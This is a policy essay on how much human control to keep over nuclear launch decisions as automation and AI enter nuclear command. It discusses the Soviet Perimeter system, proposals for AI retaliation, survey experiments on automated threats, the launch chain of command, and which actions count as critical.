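The Soviet Union gave part of the commander's job to sensors. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to ensure retaliation even if an American attack killed the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked:

1. Somebody switched the system on.
2. It watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, using radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors.
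3. If it detected one, it checked whether a communications link to the leadership was still working.
4. If the link was dead, it assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

People still had to switch the system on and act in the bunker, which is why Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter semi-autonomous. They add that it may still be active in some form. The public does not know whether Russia has changed the conditions, or how much freedom the official in the bunker has to refuse.

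In one respect Perimeter was safer than launch on warning. Moonrise or a training tape can trigger a false warning of attack, but neither produces the combination of radiation, ground shock and a pressure wave that Perimeter checked for. A leader who trusted the system would also have had less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning, since retaliation would follow even if the leader died waiting for confirmation.

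The weak step is inferring from a failed link that the leaders are dead. An accident with a Soviet warhead while the link was down for some other reason would have met both conditions. The official would then have been the only remaining safeguard. He might have known something the sensors could not detect, such as that there was no crisis with the United States. But the system would have indicated that his government was dead, and he would have had no superior to ask.

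### The case for an American version

In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in *War on the Rocks* that the United States might need its own Dead Hand, "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", though they admitted that the idea might seem unfathomable. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument in *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of their study. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave the United States less time to respond to a first strike. An enemy might then believe that it could destroy American nuclear command before anybody gave an order, which would make an attack more tempting.

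The problem behind this argument is real. Some attacks might give no warning, and a threat to retaliate is weak if it depends on one person surviving. An automated response would also presumably follow instructions that people had written with time to think, which may be better than whatever a frightened leader would choose in three minutes.

Critics reply that such a system would sometimes be wrong, with no one like Petrov to recognize a false alarm. The Soviets had a computer program, VRYAN, that estimated the risk of an American first strike, and they fed it mostly data that confirmed their suspicions. An American intelligence review later found that the program's bias contributed to the war scare of 1983. Speed makes such errors harder to stop. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but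 the destruction of a city could not be reversed.

An enemy might also tamper with the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, in which officers, officials and academics played out a crisis. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in the other side's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an advantage launched a nuclear attack. An automatic system that seemed open to hacking could therefore make the attack it was built to deter more likely.

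Another reply is that the United States needs such a system less than the proposal suggests. Submarines on patrol would survive a first strike, so retaliation does not have to be fast. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that submarines are useless if nobody is left to give the order. That is true, but it is a problem of succession and communications, which a government can work on without letting a machine decide.

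The risk of a mistaken launch would depend heavily on what triggered the system. A system that waited for nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership would share Perimeter's main protection against false alarms. One that acted on warning data would have every weakness of launch on warning, with nobody to notice a false alarm. The shorter warning times that worry Lowther and McGiffin create pressure for the second kind. Few people want either kind, even among those fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear command. Cox and Williams, who argue that AI can strengthen nuclear stability, say there should always be a human in the loop for targeting and use.

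### Why a government might want less discretion

Perimeter existed to deter an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a government could use automation to get its way in a conflict it had started. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed country would be close to suicide, so the target may expect the leader to back down. The usual comparison is with a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, because the prospect of disaster would not stop the computer from launching.

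They tested the idea in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept the final decision on whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected such an attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

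The first study randomly gave each of 800 members of the public one of the two explicit threats. The second, with about 1,060 people, removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because a real system might allow an override. The third used this milder wording with 117 members of parliament, who read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
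|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (38.5% and 39.1%) |
| Support for attacking anyway | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (26.3% and 28.2%) |

In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the threat Putin controlled. The MPs also became less willing to attack, which is odd because they did not think nuclear use was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have expected backing down to be easier to justify to voters. The MPs' shift was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale, and the sample was small.

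*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for a wider audience, says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That is a fair summary of the first study but too strong for the other two. Together, the studies support the weaker claim that automation sometimes helps a threat and did not clearly hurt it. In the first study, people who read the automated threat were no more supportive of military spending or of keeping Britain's own nuclear weapons than those who read the other threat, so using a machine brought no obvious extra disadvantage for the threatening country.

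Even this weaker result should trouble anyone who relies on promises of human control, because those promises depend on governments wanting to keep the decision. In a game of chicken, being free to change one's mind is a weakness, so a leader might gain by giving up that freedom or seeming to. *Delegating Destruction* notes that Russia, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, had not publicly committed to human control over nuclear weapons. Russia's vague statement on human judgment a few months later probably does not rule out a system like the one in the experiment.

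Several things reduce the incentive to automate nuclear threats. The participants learned from their own intelligence agencies that the system was on, but a real government would struggle to prove this because it could secretly keep an off switch. Leaders who have spent their careers acquiring power may be unwilling to hand any of it to software. Automating a threat also helps only if the other side hasn't done the same. If both sides did, a false alarm could start a war that neither leader wanted or could stop.

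### Setting a rule and deciding a case

Schwartz and Horowitz point out that automatic launch would still leave some human choice, since people would design the system, switch it on and perhaps decline to override it. A government could use this to claim that even a fully automatic launch was a human decision, because humans wrote the rule and a human activated it knowing what it would do.

That is enough to make those humans responsible. But a person who sets a rule in advance judges only a description of a situation, which may leave out a fact that a person deciding at the time could act on. Suppose a leader orders a machine to retaliate if there is a nuclear explosion on home soil and the capital has been silent for an hour. One night, a warhead explodes by accident in a storage depot outside the capital, and the blast cuts the communications lines. An officer who gets a call from a survivor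 at the depot can hold back. The machine launches as instructed, although the leader would not have wanted it to. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, it fails to track the leader's reasons.

By this standard, a President who chooses from a prepared list decides the case, or at least whether to strike, although planners have settled most of what the strike would involve. A Prime Minister who writes "retaliate" sets a rule, and the submarine commander decides whether the case falls under it. Perimeter's official also faced the actual case, with less information and probably less freedom. If a machine checks the conditions and launches by itself, nobody decides the case.

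The difference is partly in timing. A leader who switches on an automatic system during a crisis knows who the enemy is and what the war is about, which is much more than a Prime Minister knows when writing letters in the first week of the job. But the leader doesn't yet know whether the attack that sets the system off will be real. Someone has to be able to find that out after the system is switched on and still stop the launch. If nobody can, a survivor's call from the depot makes no difference, however carefully people thought about the rule beforehand.

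## How far down the chain of command should the requirement reach?

The person who can still stop a launch might be the President, a general, a warning officer or one of the two officers who turn the keys. Whether a promise of human control should require a human in all of these positions depends partly on the different jobs people do at the lower ranks. Launch crews carry out orders from above, while the people who watch the sensors send information up the chain.

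### Two reasons to have a person at the bottom

A government may want the person at the launch console to carry out a valid order reliably, even after an attack has destroyed equipment and cut communications. It may also want that person to stop a wrong order. Vaddi said on ChinaTalk that the usual aim is for a nuclear weapon to always work when its owner wants it to and never go off without authorisation. Specialists call the first positive control and the second negative control. Neither covers an authentic order that the President should not have given.

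The American military measures how well the first purpose is met. STRATCOM's instruction SI 526-01, from June 2020, defines the reliability of "command and control procedures" as the probability that crews will receive a valid Emergency Action Message and perform all the actions needed to commit a weapon. According to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, which uses a copy his institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, timing runs from when a command centre transmits the message to when the weapon leaves, and the crew has to complete every step in between within a time limit. Twice a year the Air Force runs simulated Minuteman launches in which crews do everything up to and including turning the keys.

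Under this definition, a crew that stopped to ask why it should launch would presumably count as a failure, like a crew whose radio had broken. Training has the same emphasis. According to University of Arkansas Press' *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016), future Minuteman officers spend two to three months at Vandenberg, an Air Force base in California, and another one or two at the base where they will serve. They practise launch tasks in a simulator until they perfect them.

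That is sensible training for the first purpose, though no public measure exists for the second. Crews can practise rejecting a message with the wrong codes, and presumably do. But an exercise can't easily show whether they would reject a correctly coded order that the President gave for a terrible reason, because the message doesn't contain the reason.

### The case of Major Hering

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training at Vandenberg to launch Minuteman missiles. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asked his teacher after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Richard Nixon was then in the middle of the Watergate scandal.

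The Air Force took Hering out of missile training. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) says he appealed for two years and eventually had to leave the service. In Slate's account, he asked how he could know that the order was lawful. Wellerstein, who tracked Hering down and interviewed him, says in *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (2017) that Hering wanted to know that it was legal, considered and sane. Wellerstein adds that Hering's career ended because he kept asking when the answers did not satisfy him, not because he asked once.

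Others probably shared Hering's worry, though he was unusual in how far he pressed it. In *19 Cl. Ct. 33* (1989), a Claims Court case brought by an officer the Air Force had discharged in 1981, a lieutenant colonel testified that concerns about using nuclear weapons were common among people in missile training.

The Air Force had a reasonable argument. An officer in a capsule in Montana can't examine the President, and an enemy who thought each crew would conduct its own inquiry might doubt that the crews would ever launch. In his 2019 essay, Wellerstein guesses that most people, even if they dislike how the Air Force treated Hering, would agree that a soldier in the silo should not make this judgment, and he then asks who should.

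That was more or less Hering's question. He told an interviewer, "I assumed there had to be some sort of checks and balances." He didn't need to assess the President himself if somebody above him had done so. Under the publicly known procedure, he can't be sure that anybody has, because the President's code proves only identity and nobody else has to agree. The military repeatedly assesses the mental fitness of people who handle nuclear weapons, but as far as Wellerstein can tell, nobody does the same for the President.

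### Who could refuse an illegal order?

American military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and disobey illegal ones. The maximum penalty for disobeying a lawful order is five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. A nuclear strike is lawful only if it complies with the law of armed conflict. Roughly, the strike must serve a military need, be aimed at military targets and not at civilians as such, and not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain.

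A Minuteman crew can't apply any of these tests. The officers enter a plan number without knowing the plan's targets or whether the United States is under attack. Knight-Boyle concludes that they have no basis for deciding whether the order is lawful. Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that people lower down presume an order is legal if it arrives through the proper chain of command. So a missile officer who refused would risk prison or worse without knowing whether the order was unlawful.

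The duty to refuse therefore falls in practice on the officers in the war room and the head of STRATCOM, who can see the warning data and talk to the President. General Kehler told Knight-Boyle that if a President had called him without warning, he would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were involved. If not, he thought the officer who took the call should say that the military needed more information, rather than simply say no. He could not imagine senior officers just carrying out an illegal order, though he admitted it was theoretically possible.

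This gives some protection against a President who orders a strike on a country that has done nothing, but much less during a war. Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff official, told Knight-Boyle that a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million American ones would be proportionate, though somebody would have to demonstrate to a lawyer that it would save them. An order can pass this test and still rest on a false warning or be a very bad idea.

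Wellerstein worries most about orders of this kind. He expects that the military would somehow avoid carrying out an "obviously bonkers" order, but doubts that it would abort a rash one that was properly authenticated and seemed reasonable. Officers have a reason not to abort such an order, since under Air Force doctrine the decision to use nuclear weapons "will always be a political decision and not a military one".

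Officials have twice tried to add their own check on a president's launch order. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the military to come to him or Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch, and in January 2021 General Milley told officers in the nuclear chain to call him if they got an order from Donald Trump. Knight-Boyle points out that the officers would not have been obliged to follow either instruction. A safeguard like this depends on people breaking the rules, which they might also do at the wrong moment.

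Wellerstein asks people who count on a military veto why they don't want to write it down. One answer is that a general who can overrule an elected President undermines civilian control. That is a strong objection, but it applies equally to an informal veto. The proposals he collects mostly avoid it by giving the veto to civilians. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, would require the agreement of the first two officials in the presidential line of succession. If nobody could reach them in time, the President would decide alone. In the version Wellerstein describes, Betts and Waxman would have the Attorney General certify that the order was legal. These proposals would involve more people at the top of the chain of command without changing the bottom.

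### Two votes out of five

Even if missile crews had grounds to refuse, the launch system would give them little power to prevent a launch. According to Knight-Boyle, a squadron has 50 missiles and five launch centres, each with a crew of two. When both officers in a centre turn their keys, that centre casts a vote, and two votes are enough to launch. A 2016 Air Force photo caption reproduced by Wellerstein confirms that two different votes enable a launch.

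A launch could therefore go ahead even if three whole crews, or six of the ten officers, refused. Four officers could prevent it, but only if each was in a different centre.

Suppose that each of the five centres independently complies half the time. There are then 32 equally likely combinations of compliance and refusal. In one of these no centre votes to launch, and in five exactly one does. In the other 26 at least two centres vote to launch, so the missiles launch about 81% of the time. To have even a 50% chance of stopping the launch, each centre would have to refuse more than two-thirds of the time.

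Submarines seem to work differently. Knight-Boyle writes that a launch reportedly needs the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. If all four must take part, one refusal is enough to stop the launch. The table compares the two systems, assuming that officers decide independently and that nobody replaces an officer who refuses.

| Chance that each officer complies | Minuteman squadron launches | Submarine launches |
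|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 6% |
| 70% | 80% | 24% |
| 90% | 99% | 66% |

Real crews would not decide independently. They have the same training and get the same message, so they would probably nearly all comply, or in some extraordinary case nearly all hesitate. A submarine captain could presumably also find another officer to do the job. But the table shows that the same kind of person at the bottom of two systems can have very different amounts of control, even though both systems would fulfill a promise of "a human at every launch console."

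The voting rule has a good purpose, since it lets two of the five centres launch if an attack destroys the other three, but prevents one crew from launching alone. It was presumably meant to allow a launch when some crews are dead, but it also allows one when some crews refuse.

Hayes objects that STRATCOM leaves the crews' reliability out of its estimate of whether a weapon will reach its target. In his illustration, a missile works 90% of the time and a crew receives and acts on the order 85% of the time, so the weapon reaches its target only 76.5% of the time. He invented the 85% because the real values are secret. For a squadron with five centres, the crews would lower the estimate much less. If each centre acted independently 85% of the time, at least two would vote to launch in 99.8% of cases. Hayes's objection is stronger for failures that affect all the centres together, such as a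 jammed network that delivers the message to none of them.

### Does a key turn involve any judgment?

The 2025 defence act refers to "positive human actions" in executing the President's decisions, but Congress did not define the phrase. The natural reading is that somebody must act before a weapon launches, so a system that launched by itself unless a person stopped it would not comply. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the section's heading as a "Sense of Congress", another sign that nobody could go to court over it.

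The act requires only positive human actions, which demands very little of a missile crew. Two officers who compare codes and turn keys have performed such actions, even if they did so entirely mechanically, without thinking about the order.

This could suggest that automating the key turn would remove only labour. Software can compare two strings better than a tired lieutenant. Automation would also remove the possibility of refusal, which is an advantage for the first purpose. And the officers have almost no information that the software would lack.

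However, the officers also make it harder for one technical fault to start a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer wrongly accepts a badly forged message once in a hundred times. Both officers in a centre would accept it once in 10,000 times, and at least two centres out of five about once in ten million, if their mistakes were independent. Software might be a thousand times more careful than an officer and accept the forgery only once in 100,000 times. But if all five centres ran the same software, they would all accept it together, so the automated squadron would be about a hundred times more likely to launch on a forgery. An attacker who controlled the software would not even have to forge a message. (Neither system would stop a forger who had stolen the real codes.)

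The officers might also notice that something is odd, because they know whether a crisis has been in the news and whether the message arrived during a test. It is unclear how much this helps, since their training and the penalties both push them to comply. Automating the key turn would probably remove a lot of labour, a useful barrier against faults and intruders, and a small amount of judgment about whether the message is genuine. It would remove hardly any judgment about whether to use nuclear weapons, because the crews exercise hardly any now.

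The case for automating the crews' jobs is weak, at least in the United States. On ChinaTalk, McGuire argued that Russia built its automatic system because it doesn't trust its people to use the weapons, while the United States is confident that its crews will follow an order. If so, automation would add little reliability. That confidence is also a reason not to count on the crews as a safeguard. Jordan Schneider, the podcast's host, said he took some comfort from having people in these jobs who aren't keen to use the weapons. Vaddi replied that the system should not depend on somebody refusing to turn a key, and that good information for the President matters more.

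### When a commander may decide alone

A human further down the chain can also have too much power. Truman wanted to keep the bomb away from the military partly because, as he said in 1948, he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop it. Within ten years, his successor had allowed some officers to make that decision themselves under certain conditions, an arrangement called predelegation.

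Eisenhower delegated authority to use nuclear weapons because early warning barely existed in the 1950s and no system could reliably carry a President's order to the forces. At a meeting in February 1956, he asked his advisers whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack wouldn't use every weapon he had. That April, he allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Broader instructions in 1959 let certain commanders respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not reach the President or had no time to try.

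Knight-Boyle traces how later presidents took this authority back. In January 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate commander facing substantial Russian military action could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the President. Kennedy left the instructions in place. Lyndon Johnson cut them back in 1968, and the last formal authority, which let the head of NORAD use low-yield weapons in defence of North America, seems to have ended in 1992, close to Blair's date of about 1993. Submarine crews still had the technical means to launch without codes from outside until the Pentagon finished fitting a new lock in 1997. Kehler said officials gradually came to see that the risks outweighed the benefits.

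A launch under these instructions would have been a human decision by any ordinary standard, because the commander would have had a radar picture, some military experience and real freedom to hold fire. The objection was that the wrong human would be deciding. So a promise that requires only "a human" somewhere in the chain would permit what Bundy warned about.

A nuclear response can be automatic without any software, and requiring a person in every link of the chain of command would not prevent this. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders code-named Furtherance included an instruction for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the President died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. People would have carried out every step, but anyone who followed the orders as written would have been applying a rule rather than deciding whether to strike,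 even if China had nothing to do with the attack.

Vaddi thinks the question of delegation could come back. The United States may have more short-range nuclear weapons in ten years, and a President who approved their use in a regional war might leave some of the timing and targeting to the commander there. Vaddi's reading of "positive human actions" would cover this commander too, even when the decision is delegated.

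That goes beyond the words of the act, which mention only the President's decisions, but it fits what such a commander would do. A theatre commander who chooses between two enemy bases, or decides that a strike is no longer necessary because the enemy column has turned back, is making a judgment that nobody in Washington has made. A missile crew makes no such judgment. If software took over the commander's choice, no human would have made it. McGuire wants a firm rule only for the first decision, and may well be right that AI would end up making some of the later ones. It is less clear why a government should accept this in advance, since the second and third strikes could decide whether a limited war becomes a general one.

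### Weapons that choose after launch

Every ballistic missile is uncrewed and cannot be recalled after launch, so an autonomous nuclear weapon would not be new in lacking a crew. It is hard to write a definition that separates such a weapon from existing missiles. A U.S. Senate bill defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. Because any one of these abilities is enough, a Minuteman missile could arguably qualify, since it engages its target without human intervention once launched.

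The important difference is whether a person has already fixed the target and the time. A Minuteman flies to coordinates that a planner chose. On ChinaTalk, Vaddi described a case in which a President approves "option 1A", an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous systems already in the region then find the targets. No American nuclear weapon does this, and Vaddi was thinking perhaps thirty years ahead. He asked whether the President would have to repeat the approval for each system.

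Such weapons would be useful mainly against mobile missile launchers, which move before a ballistic missile can reach them. Vaddi noted that a non-nuclear drone waiting nearby might be able to destroy a launcher, freeing a nuclear weapon for another use. A non-nuclear drone that mistook a timber lorry for a launcher would kill some people, but a nuclear-armed drone making the same mistake would destroy a large area that no President, planner or crew had decided to attack. The approval of option 1A would cover that mistake only in that it authorised the search.

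A bomber's crew can report that the target has gone, and a commander can recall the aircraft hours after take-off. An uncrewed aircraft could still be recalled as long as its radio link worked. Planners would have to decide what it does if the link fails. Returning home is the safe answer, but it would give the enemy a reason to jam the link.

McGuire would be comfortable with a clear ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, because such weapons would probably add little to what missiles and crewed aircraft can already do. He mentioned that Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, worries American officials because of the risk of accident and escalation. How autonomous Poseidon would be after release isn't publicly known.

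A ban on nuclear weapons that select their own targets would not require the United States to give up anything it has now. It would also be easier to state than a general rule about humans at lower ranks, because it would apply to one machine and one function.

### What does another warning officer add?

The argument for keeping people at low ranks is much stronger for information moving up the chain. A missile officer knows less about the situation than the President does, but a warning officer may know more, as Petrov did, because he or she can see the raw data and knows how the sensors behave. If software replaces that officer, there may be no one left in the chain with that knowledge.

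This doesn't mean that every additional officer helps. Suppose that an officer stops half of all false alerts and wrongly stops 1% of real ones, and takes thirty seconds. The numbers are again invented. If officers work one after another and make mistakes independently, the results are:

| Officers in a row | Delay | False alerts that get through | Real alerts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
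| 1 | 30 seconds | 50% | 99% |
| 2 | 1 minute | 25% | 98% |
| 3 | 1.5 minutes | 13% | 97% |
| 4 | 2 minutes | 6% | 96% |

Each officer takes thirty seconds, but the first stops 50 of every 100 false alerts and the fourth stops about six. If the President has about six minutes, as Blair says, four officers in a row would use a third of that time. They would also miss one real attack in 25.

If all four worked from one screen and made the same mistakes, half of the false alerts would still get through after two minutes of checking.

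People may also check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. Wellerstein warns that people in larger groups may all give up individual responsibility, while smaller groups are more prone to groupthink. He is writing about people who would share the authority to order a strike, so applying this to warning officers is a guess, though a plausible one. Suppose that each of four officers relies on the other three and stops only 20% of false alerts instead of 50%. About 41% would get through (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Two officers who each stopped 50% would let through only 25%, in half the time.

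A better arrangement would have officers work at the same time instead of one after another. One could look at the satellite data while another checked for a sensor fault and a third checked what the other country's forces were doing. Their reports could reach the briefer together, so the delay would be only as long as the slowest officer took. None would need the power to stop the alert, and if each could only attach a comment, no single mistake could hide a real attack from the President. The comments would have to stay separate, because averaging them into one confidence level would hide disagreement between officers looking at different evidence, which is the most useful thing for the President to know.

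A rule that counted the humans between the sensor and the President would reward the wrong design, because it would score four officers reading one screen higher than two officers with different sources.

### Three places to draw the line

The narrowest position requires a human decision only from the leader. McGuire comes close to it, and so does the sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on. The best argument for it is that the decision to use nuclear weapons is political and belongs to someone the public can hold to account. It is also short enough for rival governments to accept, and it leaves engineers free to automate jobs that people do badly, such as finding a route through a damaged network. Its main weakness is that a leader can decide only on the information he or she receives. If software assessed the attack, ranked the options and wrote the briefing, the leader would be the only human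 in the process and would be poorly placed to find a mistake in the software's work.

A middle position extends the requirement to the warning officers, the briefer and the senior advisers who inform the leader. Kehler's account of how the American system ought to work is close to this, since he relies on officers who question the evidence and the order before anything goes to the crews. These people have something of their own to contribute, and they act while the outcome can still be changed. But nobody can say exactly who belongs in the group. An intelligence analyst who wrote one line of a summary three days earlier may have shaped the decision more than the Secretary of Defense, who failed to connect to the call. The position also depends heavily on advisers who may be absent or afraid, or who may all have read the same machine-written report, and it does not cover how a machine carries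 out the order.

The widest position requires a human in every link, including the launch crews. The 2025 act leans toward this position for the execution of orders, especially as Vaddi reads it. With people at each step, no single software fault or intruder can turn a false message into a launch, and a leader who wanted to do something monstrous would need the cooperation of many others. But most of those people would have very little information with which to judge an order. The rule would fill the chain with officers who press buttons because a light came on, and a government could cite their number as proof of control. It would also add delay in the case where time is shortest.

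The middle position seems the best of the three because it puts people where they have information that the machine lacks, but it needs two additions from the widest position. First, anyone who chooses a target or a time after the President's decision should be a person. This covers theatre commanders and would exclude drones that find their own targets. Second, the final launch should still require physical actions by several people whom no shared software can replace. These crews would be there to block forgeries and faults. Nobody should describe them as a second opinion on whether to fight a nuclear war, because they have neither the information nor the votes to give one.

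## Which actions are critical to a nuclear decision?

Governments that promise human control over "critical" actions have not said which actions those are. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that neither nuclear-armed states nor other countries had fully worked out what should stay under human control. It also reports that when the United States sought support for its 2023 declaration on military AI, officials from states without nuclear weapons questioned the clause on human control. In private, they worried that it would make human decisions to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

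Without a definition, a government can automate almost any step and say afterwards that it wasn't critical.

### Ways to draw the line

One way to identify the critical actions is to list the functions that people should control. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross told governments that people should keep significant control over the "critical functions" of any weapon, meaning selecting and attacking targets. No official list exists for nuclear command, but some experts have proposed entries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* advises against automated retaliatory launch and calls fully autonomous nuclear weapons highly risky. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) would keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets, both in peacetime plans and during a war.

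A list of critical functions is easy to read, but the functions overlap. American doctrine includes "assessment" in both situation monitoring and decision-making, so it would be unclear whether a list that named only decision-making covered the judgment that an attack is under way. Lists would also differ between countries. Su and colleagues point out that several judgments matter under Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, including whether a conventional attack critically threatens the state and how badly an attack has damaged important infrastructure. In India, a cabinet committee reviews the targeting strategy for retaliation and the procedures for each stage of alert.

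Another way to identify critical actions is to count the human decisions that remain between an action and launch. *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (Arms Control Association, 2024), by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, comes close to this. It argues that states should separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, and have a person translate the output of one into the other. Kimball would keep the two kinds of system physically disconnected.

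Three more tests are possible. Nobody has published them as definitions of "critical", but Lin's conditions for lower-risk AI supply most of the material:

- *Effect.* Could an error in this action change the leader's decision, or cause or prevent a launch?
- *Time.* Would people have too little time to catch the error?
- *Independence.* Would they lack a source of information that the error had not affected?

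In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin looks for low stakes, a similar product in commercial use, a system that can carry on if the AI fails, and some way to limit the damage, besides time for review and a ground truth to check against. He explains that these conditions have no common scale, but that an application makes more sense the more of them it meets. This approach works for comparing a maintenance program with one that recommends strikes, but less well for deciding which actions are critical, because one missing condition can be enough to make one critical. An application could have a commercial counterpart, a backup and a clear ground truth, and still be unacceptable if its errors took effect before anybody could review them.

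Effect, time and independence are more useful when combined. An action is critical if an error in it could change the outcome and people would probably not catch the error in time using other information.

### Eleven actions

The table applies all five tests to the American system during a missile attack. A "yes" always counts towards calling an action critical. The function test here uses only two of the five functions in American doctrine, decision-making and force direction.

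| Action | On the function list? | Close to launch? | Could an error change the outcome? | Too late to catch it? | No independent source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing one line of background intelligence | No | No | Rarely | No | Sometimes |
| Screening officers for nuclear duty | No | No | Rarely | No | No |
| Setting a detection threshold | No | No | Yes | If set too high | Partly |
| Assessing an attack | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | At first |
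| Generating strike options | No | Partly | Yes | In a crisis | Yes |
| Recommending an option | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing an option | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authenticating the President | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Routing the message | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Turning the keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cancelling a strike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

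Choosing an option is critical by every test, but screening officers is not critical by any of them, even though it concerns who gets near the weapons. Lin suggests that AI could continuously check the records of people in nuclear jobs and flag worrying ones for a human to review. A wrong flag would cause an officer some trouble, and if the AI missed a worrying record, the officer's colleagues and commanders would still be watching.

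#### Detection thresholds

An engineer may set a detection threshold months before any alert and hundreds of miles from a missile, so neither the function list nor closeness to launch would cover that work. But the threshold determines which events the warning crew sees. In an invented example, a satellite records 1,000 harmless hot spots a year. With a low threshold, the software flags ten of them a year and detects 99.9% of real missiles. With a high threshold, it flags one every ten years and detects 95% of real missiles.

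Either setting would detect an attack with 200 missiles, but the high threshold would miss a single missile one time in 20. Choosing between the settings may look like calibration, but it is a policy decision about how many false alarms a country will accept to avoid missing a small attack.

A person can choose a threshold once, with plenty of time, and let software apply it thousands of times. An action can therefore be critical without a person having to approve every instance of it. But a learning system that retrains itself on new data can change the threshold without anyone deciding to. A government that took this risk seriously would treat each new version of the software as a new decision and have a named person approve it before it is used.

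#### Options

People disagree most about software that generates strike options. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* defends it by comparing it with the present arrangement, in which a President has only minutes to choose. An AI tool could tailor options to the situation and estimate the military effects and civilian deaths from each, which might let the President weigh them more carefully than is possible now. Days of deliberation with many advisers could still produce a better decision, but a President under attack wouldn't have that time.

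This is a good reason to want better options, but not to exempt the software that writes them. Nobody can check a set of options against a correct answer. Lin's distinction between planning ahead and choosing targets in real time matters because planners can spend weeks looking for mistakes in an option that software proposes in peacetime, but not if it proposes the same option two minutes before the briefing.

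Kimball's ban would rule out both uses. A narrower rule would allow software to propose options in peacetime but require a human planner to review each one before it enters the President's list. During an attack, the software could show what those reviewed options would do in the current situation, but could not add new ones. This would give up some of the flexibility General Cotton wanted, but it would keep a President from choosing a strike that no person had examined.

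#### Routes and codes

Routing has the opposite pattern. It comes minutes before launch and is part of force direction, so a list of functions reserved for people would include it. But a routing program can't create an order, because crews check the codes in the message whichever route it took. A bad route mostly causes delay, and the sender can use several routes at once and ask for acknowledgement. A delay could be serious if the message was a cancellation, so the sensible rule is to automate the choice of route and have a person confirm that a cancellation has arrived.

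Software could also compare the codes used in authentication, but it can't easily notice that the person reading the code sounds drugged or coerced, or isn't the President. Officers on the line may know the President's voice and what has been happening that day. Automating the comparison would lose little as long as a person still had to be satisfied that the speaker was the President and wasn't drugged or coerced.

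#### When a posture changes

An action can be critical in one country but not in another. Lin argues that nobody can judge the risk of AI in nuclear command without considering which nuclear forces a country has. If the United States got rid of its silo-based missiles, for example, a false warning would be less dangerous because leaders would no longer have to decide whether to launch those missiles before an attack destroyed them. Britain has no silos, so it already has more time to find out whether a warning is false.

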